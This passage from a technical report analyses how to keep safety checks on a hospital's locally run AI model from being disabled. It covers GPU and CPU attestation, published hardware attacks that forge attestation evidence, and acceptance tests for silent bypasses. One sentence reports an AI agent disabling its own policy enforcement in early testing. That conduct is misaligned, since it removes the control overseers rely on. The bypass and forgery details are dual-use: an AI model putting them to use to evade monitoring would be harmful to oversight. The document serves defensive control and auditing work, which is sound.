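- A test of whether data is in the GPU's own memory, since fetching it from elsewhere takes longer.

For the timed calculations, the challenger averages the response times over several rounds and compares the average with 1/λ, where λ is the lowest acceptable number of rounds per second. Suppose the regulator expects at least one round every two seconds, so λ is 0.5 and the limit is 2 seconds. An otherwise idle GPU might average 1.6 seconds and pass. If it were also running a hidden copy of the model, it might average 2.7 seconds and fail. (These times are invented.)

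Monfared and colleagues report that such measurements can reveal meaningful patterns of use even when both the host and the GPU are untrusted. But they call the measurements heuristic indicators and do not claim to offer proof or full resistance to an attacker.

The measurements would be of little use for the hospital's probe because they estimate how much work a GPU is doing without identifying the program. A probe like those in LMSM slows the engine by only a few percent, so the normal variation in doctors' requests would probably hide its removal. The regulator might detect a second model on a GPU it knew about, but not on one the hospital hadn't declared. The tasks also use power and compete with doctors' requests for the GPU.

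### Hopper and Blackwell

With confidential mode, the hospital also has to consider that data could be exposed in the GPU's memory, on the connection to the processor, or on NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs encrypt the data they exchange with the confidential VM.

The H100, a Hopper GPU, is generally described as leaving both its memory and the NVLink connections between GPUs unencrypted, while Blackwell GPUs are said to encrypt both. Asad and Grunseid's benchmarks support the claim about Blackwell's NVLink connections, since encrypted traffic between B200s, which are Blackwell GPUs, caused much of the slowdown they measured. The claim about memory is less certain, so the hospital should ask NVIDIA to confirm it in writing for the exact GPU and configuration.

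NVLink encryption matters if the hospital's model needs several GPUs, because the activations that the probe reads may cross those links. Unencrypted GPU memory is harder to exploit than unencrypted server memory, because an H100's memory chips are in the same package as its processor, while a server's memory modules plug into sockets on the motherboard. NVIDIA excludes physical attacks from its confidential-computing guarantees, so even with Blackwell the regulator would have no guarantee against an attacker who can open the server.

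### Attacks on the processor's evidence

In 2025 and 2026, researchers published several attacks on the processor technology behind attestation. Two of them use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module.

The cheaper attack is Battering RAM (September 2025), developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. KU Leuven says the interposer cost less than 50 euros and that the attack needs only limited physical access to the motherboard. It affects Intel's SGX enclaves and AMD's SEV-SNP, the technology behind AMD's confidential VMs. On Intel servers, the attacker can read and write protected memory, including attestation keys. AMD acknowledges in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that the confidentiality and integrity of confidential VMs are at risk. At the hospital, an attacker who compromised integrity could change the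 probe's threshold in a running VM without changing the VM's launch measurement.

AMD and Intel both say physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD plans no fix, and Intel does not intend to give the problem a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers say no software or firmware update can fix the flaw.

In October 2025, TEE.fail extended interposer attacks to servers with newer DDR5 memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) puts the equipment cost at under $1,000, compared with about $170,000 in earlier work. The attacker needs physical access and control of the operating-system kernel. On a fully updated Intel server, the researchers extracted a key that let them sign false evidence for software running outside any TEE. On an AMD server, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential VM.

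Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected and repeats that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations, for the same reason.

The third attack uses only software and needs no physical access. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first to support SEV-SNP. Their attacker fully controls the host and can change its firmware, and confidential VMs are supposed to withstand such an attacker.

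The secret matters because AMD ties each signing key to a firmware version. In simplified form, the processor starts with a root seed *s*₂₅₅ and repeatedly computes *s*ᵢ₋₁ = H(*s*ᵢ), where H is a hash function. Firmware version *v* receives a key derived from *s*ᵥ. Newer firmware can compute the seeds of older versions, but older firmware cannot reverse the hash to get newer ones, so a verifier can normally rely on the version number in the evidence. An attacker who has the root seed can compute every seed and sign evidence for any version.

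In *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (May 12, 2026), AMD calls the first stage a "legacy attack" that it mitigated in 2021 and says it does not work on later firmware. According to Shen and Qin, when they reported the second stage, AMD replied that no action was necessary because that stage depends on the first.

This may reassure an owner who keeps a server updated, but it doesn't help the regulator, because an attacker who controls the host can go back to older firmware and then forge evidence that names the newest version. The vendor's verifier should therefore not accept evidence from EPYC 7003 processors, the series that includes Milan, when it has to guard against the hospital.

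An attack called Fabricked also let a malicious host break SEV-SNP without physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that the attack gave full access to a confidential VM's memory, could forge attestation reports and succeeded every time. AMD released fixes for four EPYC series in November and December 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the version values that appear in attestation evidence after the update, so a verifier can reject unpatched machines. This check gives little assurance on Milan, because a forger can claim the patched version.

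| Attack | Access needed | Equipment cost | Processors affected | Guarantee lost | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Physical access to the motherboard | Under €50 | Intel third-generation Xeon with DDR4 memory; AMD servers with SEV-SNP | Secrecy and integrity of protected memory; secrecy of Intel attestation keys | Out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the kernel | Under $1,000 | Intel fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 EPYC | Truth of Intel's evidence; secrecy of keys in AMD's confidential VMs | Out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
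| Milan key extraction | Control of the host and its firmware | No special hardware | AMD EPYC 7003 | Truth of the evidence, including the firmware version | First stage mitigated in 2021; no action on the second |
| Fabricked | Control of the host | No special hardware | AMD EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 | Secrecy and integrity of VM memory; truth of the evidence | Firmware updates |

Vendors sometimes fix attacks that they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 2026) described an attack that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the processor's security chip. AMD said the attack fell outside the threat model but provided updates anyway. The regulator should therefore find out whether a fix exists for each attack, including those the vendor calls out of scope.

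### Why the two memory attacks work

The two interposer attacks share a root cause, which is that current server processors encrypt memory deterministically. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, explains that the result depends on the key, the data and the memory address:

*C* = E(*K*, *a*, *P*),

where *K* is the key, *a* the address, *P* the data and *C* the encrypted form written to memory. As long as the key stays the same, writing the same data to the same address always produces the same *C*.

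If memory encryption always encrypts the same value at the same location in the same way, it reveals when data repeats. For example, a location that stores 1 if the probe has refused a request and 0 otherwise has only two possible encrypted forms. Someone watching the memory connection cannot decrypt them directly, but can see when the value changes and may work out which form means "refused". TEE.fail exploits the same weakness to attack much more valuable data, the processor's signing keys.

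Deterministic encryption also doesn't show whether data is current, because an old encrypted value remains valid at its address after the program writes a new one. Battering RAM interferes with how addresses map to physical memory, and the encryption alone does not detect this. Intel says its memory encryption gives no integrity or replay protection against an attacker with physical access.

An earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, resisted these attacks because its encryption included a value that changed at every write. Chuang and colleagues say that switching to deterministic encryption helped raise the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. A large language model would not fit in 512 megabytes, so restoring the old design would not solve the hospital's problem.

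The Milan attack instead exploits flaws in AMD's firmware and in the protection of the fuses that store the root secret, so better memory encryption would not have prevented it.

### What forged processor evidence does to GPU evidence

None of these attacks extracted a key from an NVIDIA GPU. The GPU's evidence can still become misleading if the processor's evidence is false.

A GPU's report alone does not show that the GPU it describes is computing the hospital's answers. Software in the confidential VM links the report to those answers, and the verifier trusts that software because of the processor's evidence. Anyone who forges that evidence can pass off any program as the trusted software.

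Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this with dstack, a toolkit for running applications in Intel's confidential VMs. They presented genuine NVIDIA evidence from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without TEE protection. Including the GPU's report in the processor's quote, as PAL\*M and KNOX do, would not prevent this, because the forger can sign a quote that contains the other computer's report.

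At the hospital, the forged evidence would produce a false answer, and the key broker would also accept it and release the key to the vendor's weights.

The attacker could use a key extracted from another Intel server to sign false evidence about software on any machine, without tampering with the hospital's approved server. Guarding the hospital's server room would not prevent this attack unless the vendor's verifier accepts only particular processors.

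### When the attacker owns the building

Schneier (2025) objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The vendors disagree, partly about who the attacker is, and the published threat model for SEV-SNP has long excluded physical attacks.

Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, point out that SEV-SNP treats the cloud company's hypervisor as hostile but trusts the company, which also houses the machine, not to attack the hardware. That trust can be reasonable for a cloud customer, because a provider that attached interposers to its own servers would risk its reputation, and its staff would find it hard to attach them secretly.

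The hospital has the same two roles, but the check is supposed to constrain the hospital itself. If the regulator leaves physical attacks out of its threat model, it has to trust the hospital, which attestation was meant to make unnecessary. Schneier's objection is therefore much stronger for a private installation than for a rented cloud server.

Physical access would also be easier to arrange at a hospital than at one of Google's data centres. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an undated forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes armed guards, biometric controls and six layers of access control at those data centres. The post says TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, while Schneier says three. Either would fit into an ordinary maintenance visit, and KU Leuven says that Battering RAM leaves no trace.

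A hospital that merely finds its text filter annoying is unlikely to physically tamper with the hardware. The danger is greater if someone wants the vendor's weights, or wants to use the model without the biological-weapons probe. That person could be a contractor with a key to the server room, acting without management's knowledge.

### Guarded data centres and proof of location

The simplest defence is to put the servers where a potential attacker cannot reach them. The hospital could rent GPUs in a guarded data centre, so its own staff would have no physical access. The regulator would then have to trust the data-centre company and its employees. The company might also have to obey secret government orders. According to the forum post, US authorities issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, and these letters carry a gag order.

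The regulator would also need evidence of where the model runs. Ordinary attestation identifies the processor and the software but not the building. According to the forum post, an attestation quote from one of Google's Intel-based confidential VMs contains no signature from Google tying the machine to its data centres, though Google was reportedly working on one. Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Nitro do provide such a signature. But Nitro does not encrypt memory, so a proof from Jin and colleagues' Nitro prototype depends on trusting the Amazon staff who have physical access to the machine.

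Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, propose a way to add the location. Their design uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security component that records what software a machine started and can sign those records. The cloud provider certifies the TPM. A verifier then goes through three steps:

1. It checks the confidential VM's evidence against the chip maker's certificates.
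2. It checks the TPM's evidence against the cloud provider's certificates.
3. It compares measurements that should appear in both and confirms that the two pieces of evidence belong to the same machine.

The third step stops an operator from combining a good certificate from a guarded machine with evidence from a machine the operator controls. Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Intel-based servers in Google's cloud. AMD's SEV-SNP lacks the run-time measurements needed for the comparison.

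The design assumes that the data centre's operator is a disinterested third party with more to lose than to gain from an attack. This is plausible for a large cloud company, but not if the hospital uses its own server room, because the hospital would then be certifying its own TPMs.

A group of blockchain projects also uses the name Proof of Cloud, for a registry of trusted machines. According to the forum post, only the first level is running. At this level, people verify that a provider controls a particular machine. The group plans to use the TPM method for the second level. Verification by people could work for a hospital with a few servers, but would be impractical for a large fleet.

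### Endorsement by the organisation in charge

TEE Anchor lets an organisation vouch for the processors it guards, without a TPM. Every processor has a unique identifier that appears in its attestation evidence or in the chip maker's certificates. The organisation confirms that the identifier is genuine, then signs a certificate for it. During attestation, the verifier performs the usual checks and also compares the identifier in the evidence with the one in the organisation's certificate.

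Checking each processor's identifier against the organisation's own list would stop someone who had extracted a key from a second-hand server, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to a processor that is not on the list. If a listed machine is sold or compromised, the organisation can revoke the machine's certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

The extra verification took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests on Intel processors, compared with the 300 to 550 milliseconds Sakurai cites for TPM evidence in the Proof of Cloud design. The TEE Anchor prototype also supports AMD's and Arm's confidential VMs, although Sakurai had to test the Arm version on emulated hardware.

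TEE Anchor does not protect a listed machine from someone who can physically reach it. Sakurai leaves this out of scope and makes the organisation responsible for its own premises and purchases. A key extracted from a listed server would match the certificate until someone noticed and revoked it, so the certificate is reliable only to the extent that the organisation controls physical access to the server.

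Intel has a similar scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsements. Sakurai says Intel already ships it as part of its attestation software, but the forum post says the tools were not yet available, so the hospital should test it before relying on it. AMD offers cloud providers a signing key that identifies them, but apparently doesn't offer one to organisations such as hospitals.

### Changes to the hardware

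A lasting fix for the two interposer attacks would need memory encryption that hides repeated data and detects old or substituted data, at the scale of a modern server. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them a microcode update cannot change the encryption engine in existing processors. The hospital would have to wait for new processors to be designed and then buy them.

Some existing features offer partial protection. Intel recommends an integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors for additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But TEE.fail works by reading memory, and an integrity check alone does not hide what an attacker reads. AMD's newer processors can hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but Chuang and colleagues got around this by observing the memory connection directly.

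The forum post also describes research into open hardware that would not depend on a chip maker or a data-centre operator. One part is a four-year programme to develop a signing device that regenerates its key from tiny variations in the silicon, so it cannot help a hospital that is choosing servers now.

| Defence | Whom the regulator has to trust | Use for servers in the hospital's building |
|---|---|---|
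| Guarded data centre | The data-centre company and its staff | None, unless another organisation controls the room |
| Proof of Cloud with a TPM | The chip maker and the provider that certifies the TPM | None if the hospital issues the certificates |
| TEE Anchor | The chip maker and the organisation that signs for and guards the processors | Useful if an independent body does both |
| New memory encryption | The chip maker | Useful even if the hospital controls the room, but needs new processors |

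### An arrangement for the hospital

If the model has to stay in the hospital's building, the hospital would need to give up physical control of the servers. The regulator's testing laboratory could take over that control as follows:

1. The laboratory buys or inspects the servers and puts them in a locked room or cage that hospital staff cannot open alone. On Intel servers, it also resets the platform's attestation identity, in case someone extracted a key earlier.
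2. It signs a certificate for each processor and publishes a list of revoked certificates.
3. The vendor's verifier accepts only those processors. It also refuses EPYC 7003 processors and any firmware without the current fixes.
4. Before anyone opens a server, the laboratory revokes its certificate and the broker stops renewing the key. The laboratory attends the repair, inspects the machine and then registers it again.

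If the vendor did not use short key leases, the laboratory would also have to confirm that the software had erased the key before the repair began.

Under this arrangement, if a memory module failed at night, the hospital might have to wait for the laboratory before replacing it. The hospital would need a spare server in the same room, or a way for doctors to work without the model. It would also have to trust the laboratory with physical access to machines that process patient records, since the laboratory's staff could carry out the same attacks.

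The vendor and the regulator could decide this is worthwhile for the biological-weapons probe but not for the text filter. If the hospital refused to give up control of the room, the vendor could offer a less dangerous model for local use and keep the more capable one in a data centre the hospital cannot enter.

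## Test the enforcement and word the claim

The regulator doesn't yet know whether the hospital's installation stops when the check is missing, even with the servers in a locked room and the key under the vendor's control. The regulator's laboratory can find out by deliberately introducing faults on the hospital's own servers before doctors start using the service. The results also determine how much the hospital can claim about its check.

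### An acceptance procedure

The laboratory should first run the approved configuration with harmless prompts and prompts known to trigger the probe. The harmless prompts will reveal a service that refuses everything, which would otherwise pass every test below. The execution record should include a policy rule for each refusal, as the records did in Zhang and colleagues' runs with released interpretability tools. Without it, the laboratory could mistake the model's own refusal for one triggered by the probe.

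It then introduces one fault at a time:

| Test | Expected refusal | How a silent failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start the service without the policy module | The launcher stops, and the broker withholds the key | The service starts, and dangerous prompts get answers or refusals that name no rule |
| 2. Start it with the wrong policy version | The launcher rejects the policy, and the broker withholds the key | The service starts, and its evidence contains the wrong policy digest |
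| 3. Start it with an unsupported engine setting | The startup check stops the engine and names the setting | The service starts, but the probe's scores are missing or never change |
| 4. Remove the probe's input during service | Affected requests get the fixed refusal, and other requests continue | Answers go out, and the records say "completed" |
| 5. Present stale evidence | The verifier rejects it, and the broker withholds the key | The broker releases the key and logs a normal release |
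| 6. Alter the log, then shorten it | The log no longer matches its signed head | The verifier accepts the log |

A refusal counts only if the enforcement caused it. If the laboratory deletes the module, the engine may fail to start because the linker cannot find `screen_row`. The laboratory should therefore also try a replacement module that allows everything, and confirm that the launcher rejects its digest.

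A wrong policy can have a valid signature. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026), which describes a way to prove how a gateway handled a request, assumes that an operator may choose a hostile policy and sign it properly. Its design uses a separate contract with the client to limit what the policy may do. The laboratory should check that the service refuses both an old policy with a known weakness and a new one that the policy author has signed but nobody has approved.

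For the engine settings, the laboratory should choose changes that the hospital's engineers might make to speed up the service. Several of the 11 configurations that LMSM refused were of this kind, such as reusing cached prompts while evaluating the policy on the host processor.

Removing the probe's input is harder to arrange, because a good startup check prevents the fault. The laboratory would need a test image that bypasses this check, as Zhang and colleagues' tests did. It should run this image with a harmless model and a separate key. If the vendor approved the test image for the real weights, the hospital could use it to run the real model with a weakened check. The laboratory should also disconnect the text filter and the message monitor, and confirm that responses and messages stop.

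The stale evidence used in the test should be valid except for its age, or the verifier might reject it for another reason. NVIDIA requires the verifier to supply a fresh nonce before key release, so a quote from yesterday should fail even though its signature is valid. The laboratory should also present a quote from a different session and one from a second copy of the approved image, since the attacker in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance* can do both.

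To test the log, the laboratory should change an entry and recompute all the later links, to see whether the verifier compares the log with a head stored elsewhere. It should then delete the last few entries. In *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance*, the software signs a close-out record, so a log without one would look incomplete. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for AI agents, reports that no log format has yet become a common standard, so the laboratory and the hospital have to agree on one. The laboratory should read the log with its own program.

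An attacker could also shorten an answer. *AEX* (2026), a design for signing the link between a request and its response, covers attackers who cut off part of a streamed response. If an attacker removed "unless the patient takes warfarin" from the end of a sentence, the doctors' application should reject the answer because its hash no longer matches the evidence.

The laboratory should repeat the procedure whenever the engine, the driver, the firmware or the policy changes. Zhang and colleagues say their tests of how LMSM handles requests apply unchanged to any new backend, so a new probe would not need a new set of tests.

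### What the number of tests proves

Suppose that each trial has the same unknown probability *p* of a failure, meaning that the service answers when it should refuse. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If the real failure rate were any higher, a run of *n* trials without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time.

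| Trials, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Changes to the guardrail's code in Jin and colleagues' tests |
| 32 | 9% | Requests with one missing observation in LMSM |
| 100 | 3% | Changes to the response in Jin and colleagues' tests |
| 384 | 0.8% | Requests without the capture in LMSM |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | None |

A bound of 26% makes Jin and colleagues' result look worse than it is, because their verifier compares hashes, and if it does this correctly once, it will almost certainly do so every time. The laboratory would learn more from reading the comparison code than from running another 90 trials.

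The upper bound for LMSM may be too low, because its 384 trials were probably not independent. Zhang and colleagues ran them under two schedules and two ways of evaluating the policy, which makes four combinations. If the requests in each combination always passed or failed together, there would be only four independent trials, and the upper bound would be 53%. The laboratory should restart the service often and vary the load, the prompt lengths and the moment of the fault, because sending more requests through the same broken process adds little information.

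The bound also applies only to faults of the kind tested that occur at random, whereas an adversary chooses deliberately. Suppose one combination of settings in 10,000 lets requests skip the probe. A laboratory that tried 384 combinations at random would have about a 4% chance of finding it. An administrator who knew about it could use it every time, raising the failure rate for their requests to 100%.

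Random audits of a running service have the same limit. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes an auditor who poses as an ordinary user to check whether a provider runs the model it advertises. The design assumes that a dishonest provider misbehaves on at least 10% of queries and cannot tell the auditor's queries from anyone else's. If every audit of a bad query detected the problem, 29 random audits would catch such a provider about 95% of the time. But if the hospital skipped the probe on only one request in 1,000, the same 29 audits would catch it about 3% of the time. The 10% assumption makes sense for a provider that cheats to save money, because cheating on only a few queries saves little, but it doesn't fit someone who needs to skip the probe only once to get a single answer about a biological weapon.

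Cryptography gives a bound that does cover an adversary who picks the case. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026), which proposes signed descriptions of an agent's tools, limits the probability of a successful attack to

*P*(attack) ≤ *P*(forge) + *P*(replay) + *P*(tamper).

The three terms are the probabilities of forging a signature, reusing an old message and changing the log undetected. The last is at most 2^−κ, where κ is a security parameter. At the common choice of κ = 128, this is too small to matter. However, the design assumes that the attacker cannot reach the private signing key, so the bound does not cover the administrator of an ordinary server.

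The laboratory should report three kinds of result separately: counts of random faults, the assumptions behind the cryptography, and attempts by skilled testers to get around the check. For the testers' attempts, it should state what access they had and how long they spent. "Two testers with full administrative access found no way to disable the probe in 80 hours" is useful evidence, but nobody can convert it into a failure rate.

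### A ladder of claims

The claims below get stronger from top to bottom, and each needs more evidence than the one above it.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Users cannot change the policy | Tests from the accounts of doctors and developers, and a list of every account that can write to the module or its settings | The operator, its administrators and all the software on the server |
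| The operator cannot change it unnoticed | A reviewed image, fresh quotes that include the policy's digest, and log heads stored outside the hospital | The processor and GPU makers, the measured code, the verifier and whoever stores the log heads |
| The operator cannot run the model without it | All of that evidence, an account of where readable copies of the weights exist, and a broker that refuses altered images | All of those parties, the vendor and the key-release authority |
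| This holds against someone with physical access | All of that evidence, and hardware whose maker includes physical attacks in its guarantee | All of those parties, with much more depending on the hardware makers |

LMSM supports the claim about users. It cannot support the others by itself, because Zhang and colleagues trust the operator.

Whether a policy change goes unnoticed depends on whether somebody checks. Camargo proposes that authorised auditors compare the attested configuration with the operator's declared policy. If the laboratory does this once a week, the hospital could run a different policy for up to a week before anyone knew, so the claim should include the interval. It should also be explicitly limited to the attested installation.

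The verifier needs protection too. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) discusses a similar problem, how to protect a server that checks a model's outputs for signs that someone is smuggling out its weights. It suggests running the server on trusted hardware, keeping its code simple enough for people to watch every change, and having independent teams run several of these servers. An attacker would then have to compromise the verification server as well as the one that runs the model. The verifier also has to know whose signature to accept. As *AEX* points out, if it trusts the wrong signer, the evidence proves only that this signer signed it.

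No evidence currently supports the claim about physical access on the Intel and AMD servers the hospital might buy, because both companies exclude physical attacks from their threat models. The hospital should instead claim that its staff cannot reach the hardware on their own, which putting the servers under the laboratory's control does support.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of governing AI models in use and treats each rating as a claim about a named adversary. Commercial technology already supports 15 of the 20, but Ansari judged none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are expert judgements, not test results. A second rater scored seven of the 20, matching Ansari on five and differing by one point on the other two. Ansari also notes that fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside the model while leaving outside controls in place,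 so anyone making a claim about the hospital's probe has to state whether anyone may fine-tune the model.

Other industries use safety cases, which are structured arguments that connect each claim about a system to the evidence for it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some AI developers and outside researchers have begun to document their safeguards in a similar way. A safety case for the hospital could have one branch for each claim in the table, which would make missing evidence easy to see.

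### What official texts ask for

The main European and American laws and standards don't define tamper resistance for runtime checks in AI services. If one did, a vendor could avoid much of this work by claiming to meet that definition.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. That would cover an intruder who disabled the hospital's probe, but not the hospital's own administrators, because they are not third parties on their own servers. The regulator has most reason to worry about these administrators.

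The *Code of Practice* that accompanies the Act is more specific. Its Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), tells developers to make their safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", assess how far anyone has circumvented, deactivated or subverted them, and leave a safety margin for that possibility. "Deactivated" clearly includes tampering, but the chapter does not specify what access the attacker should have in these assessments or which result would be good enough.

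The chapter mentions attested TEEs as a way to protect model weights that the developer has not released. Neither this advice nor NVIDIA's architecture requires the protected image to contain a runtime check.

The chapter's scope is also narrow. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission's page about the code, describes it as voluntary and says this chapter concerns only the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed only this chapter. Neither the hospital nor the policy author would have duties under it. Samwald and colleagues do ask developers to consider, as far as they can foresee, what software others may build the model into, because that software can affect whether the safeguards work.

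The code requires developers to give independent evaluators access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already assessed. If the hospital's vendor has signed the code, it may therefore have to let evaluators run the model without the probe, and the claim "this model cannot run without its check" would be false.

The relevant US text is SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls from the standards institute NIST. Control AC-25 specifies a reference monitor that meets Anderson's three requirements from 1972, and SR-9 specifies a tamper protection programme. The catalogue was not written for AI, and each organisation must decide which policies the reference monitor should enforce.

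NIST plans to explain how these controls apply to AI in a series of documents called overlays. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (last updated October 20, 2026), lists a concept paper and an outline but no finished overlay. The outline covers predictive AI, while the overlay for language models would matter more to the hospital. NIST (2025) also said it might map the controls to its draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models if it had the resources.

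### Rewriting an absolute claim

There is no official definition, so a claim has to define its own terms. According to Help Net Security, Jozu's product for controlling AI agents has "guardrails that cannot be disabled". The phrase does not specify who cannot disable them. It presumably means the agent, because an agent had disabled Jozu's enforcement in early testing. It almost certainly does not include the customer's central security team, which sets the policies.

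Tamper resistance also depends on the configuration. Jozu offers the product for servers, laptops and edge devices, but describes hypervisor isolation as a feature for environments that need the highest assurance. An employee with administrative rights on a laptop has far more control over the software than an agent inside an isolated container.

A more precise version would name the actor, the access, the configuration and the date:

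> In version 2.1, with hypervisor isolation turned on, an AI agent that can run any command inside its container cannot stop the policy engine, change its policies or erase its log. An independent laboratory tested this on 12 October 2026. The claim does not cover the customer's security team, administrators of the host machine or anyone with physical access to it.

The version number, laboratory and date are invented, and Jozu would have to supply real test results before anyone relied on the statement. But a buyer could test a claim with this wording, and could see at once that it offers no protection against the owner of a laptop.

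### The hospital's claim

The hospital has three checks with different protection, so one sentence cannot describe them all. Suppose it runs the probe and the text filter in the vendor's confidential VM, keeps the message monitor on its own messaging server, and has given the laboratory control of the GPU servers. With invented dates and versions, its claim could read:

> This claim applies from 1 February 2027 to image version 5, policy version 5 and the four servers on the laboratory's list. Nobody may fine-tune the model. Doctors, the application's developers and the model acting through its tools cannot disable or change the probe, the text filter or the message monitor. Hospital administrators with full control of the host software cannot decrypt the vendor's weights unless an approved image containing the probe and the text filter is running. They can change or remove the message monitor.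 If the vendor and the laboratory withdraw their approval, running copies stop within 24 hours. The probe evaluates every generation step, and the text filter examines every response before release. The service refuses a request if either check fails to run, but either check may still allow harmful text it does not recognise. The claim does not cover anyone who opens a server without the laboratory present, the vendor's own copies of the model or copies given to evaluators. It depends on the makers of the processors and GPUs, the vendor, the laboratory, the key-release authority and the serving engine having no exploitable flaw. The laboratory completed its acceptance tests on 20 January 2027 and publishes the results. The claim ends on 1 August 2027, or earlier if anyone changes the image, the policy, the firmware, the servers or the key-release rules.

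The hospital could not sign this today using only existing products. Someone would first have to make LMSM run in trusted hardware and put the result through the acceptance tests.

If the hospital kept control of the server room, it would have to add its own staff to the people the claim does not cover. If it used GPUs without confidential mode, it would have to drop the paragraph about decrypting the weights. It could then say only that doctors, developers and the model cannot switch the checks off, and that its administrators can.
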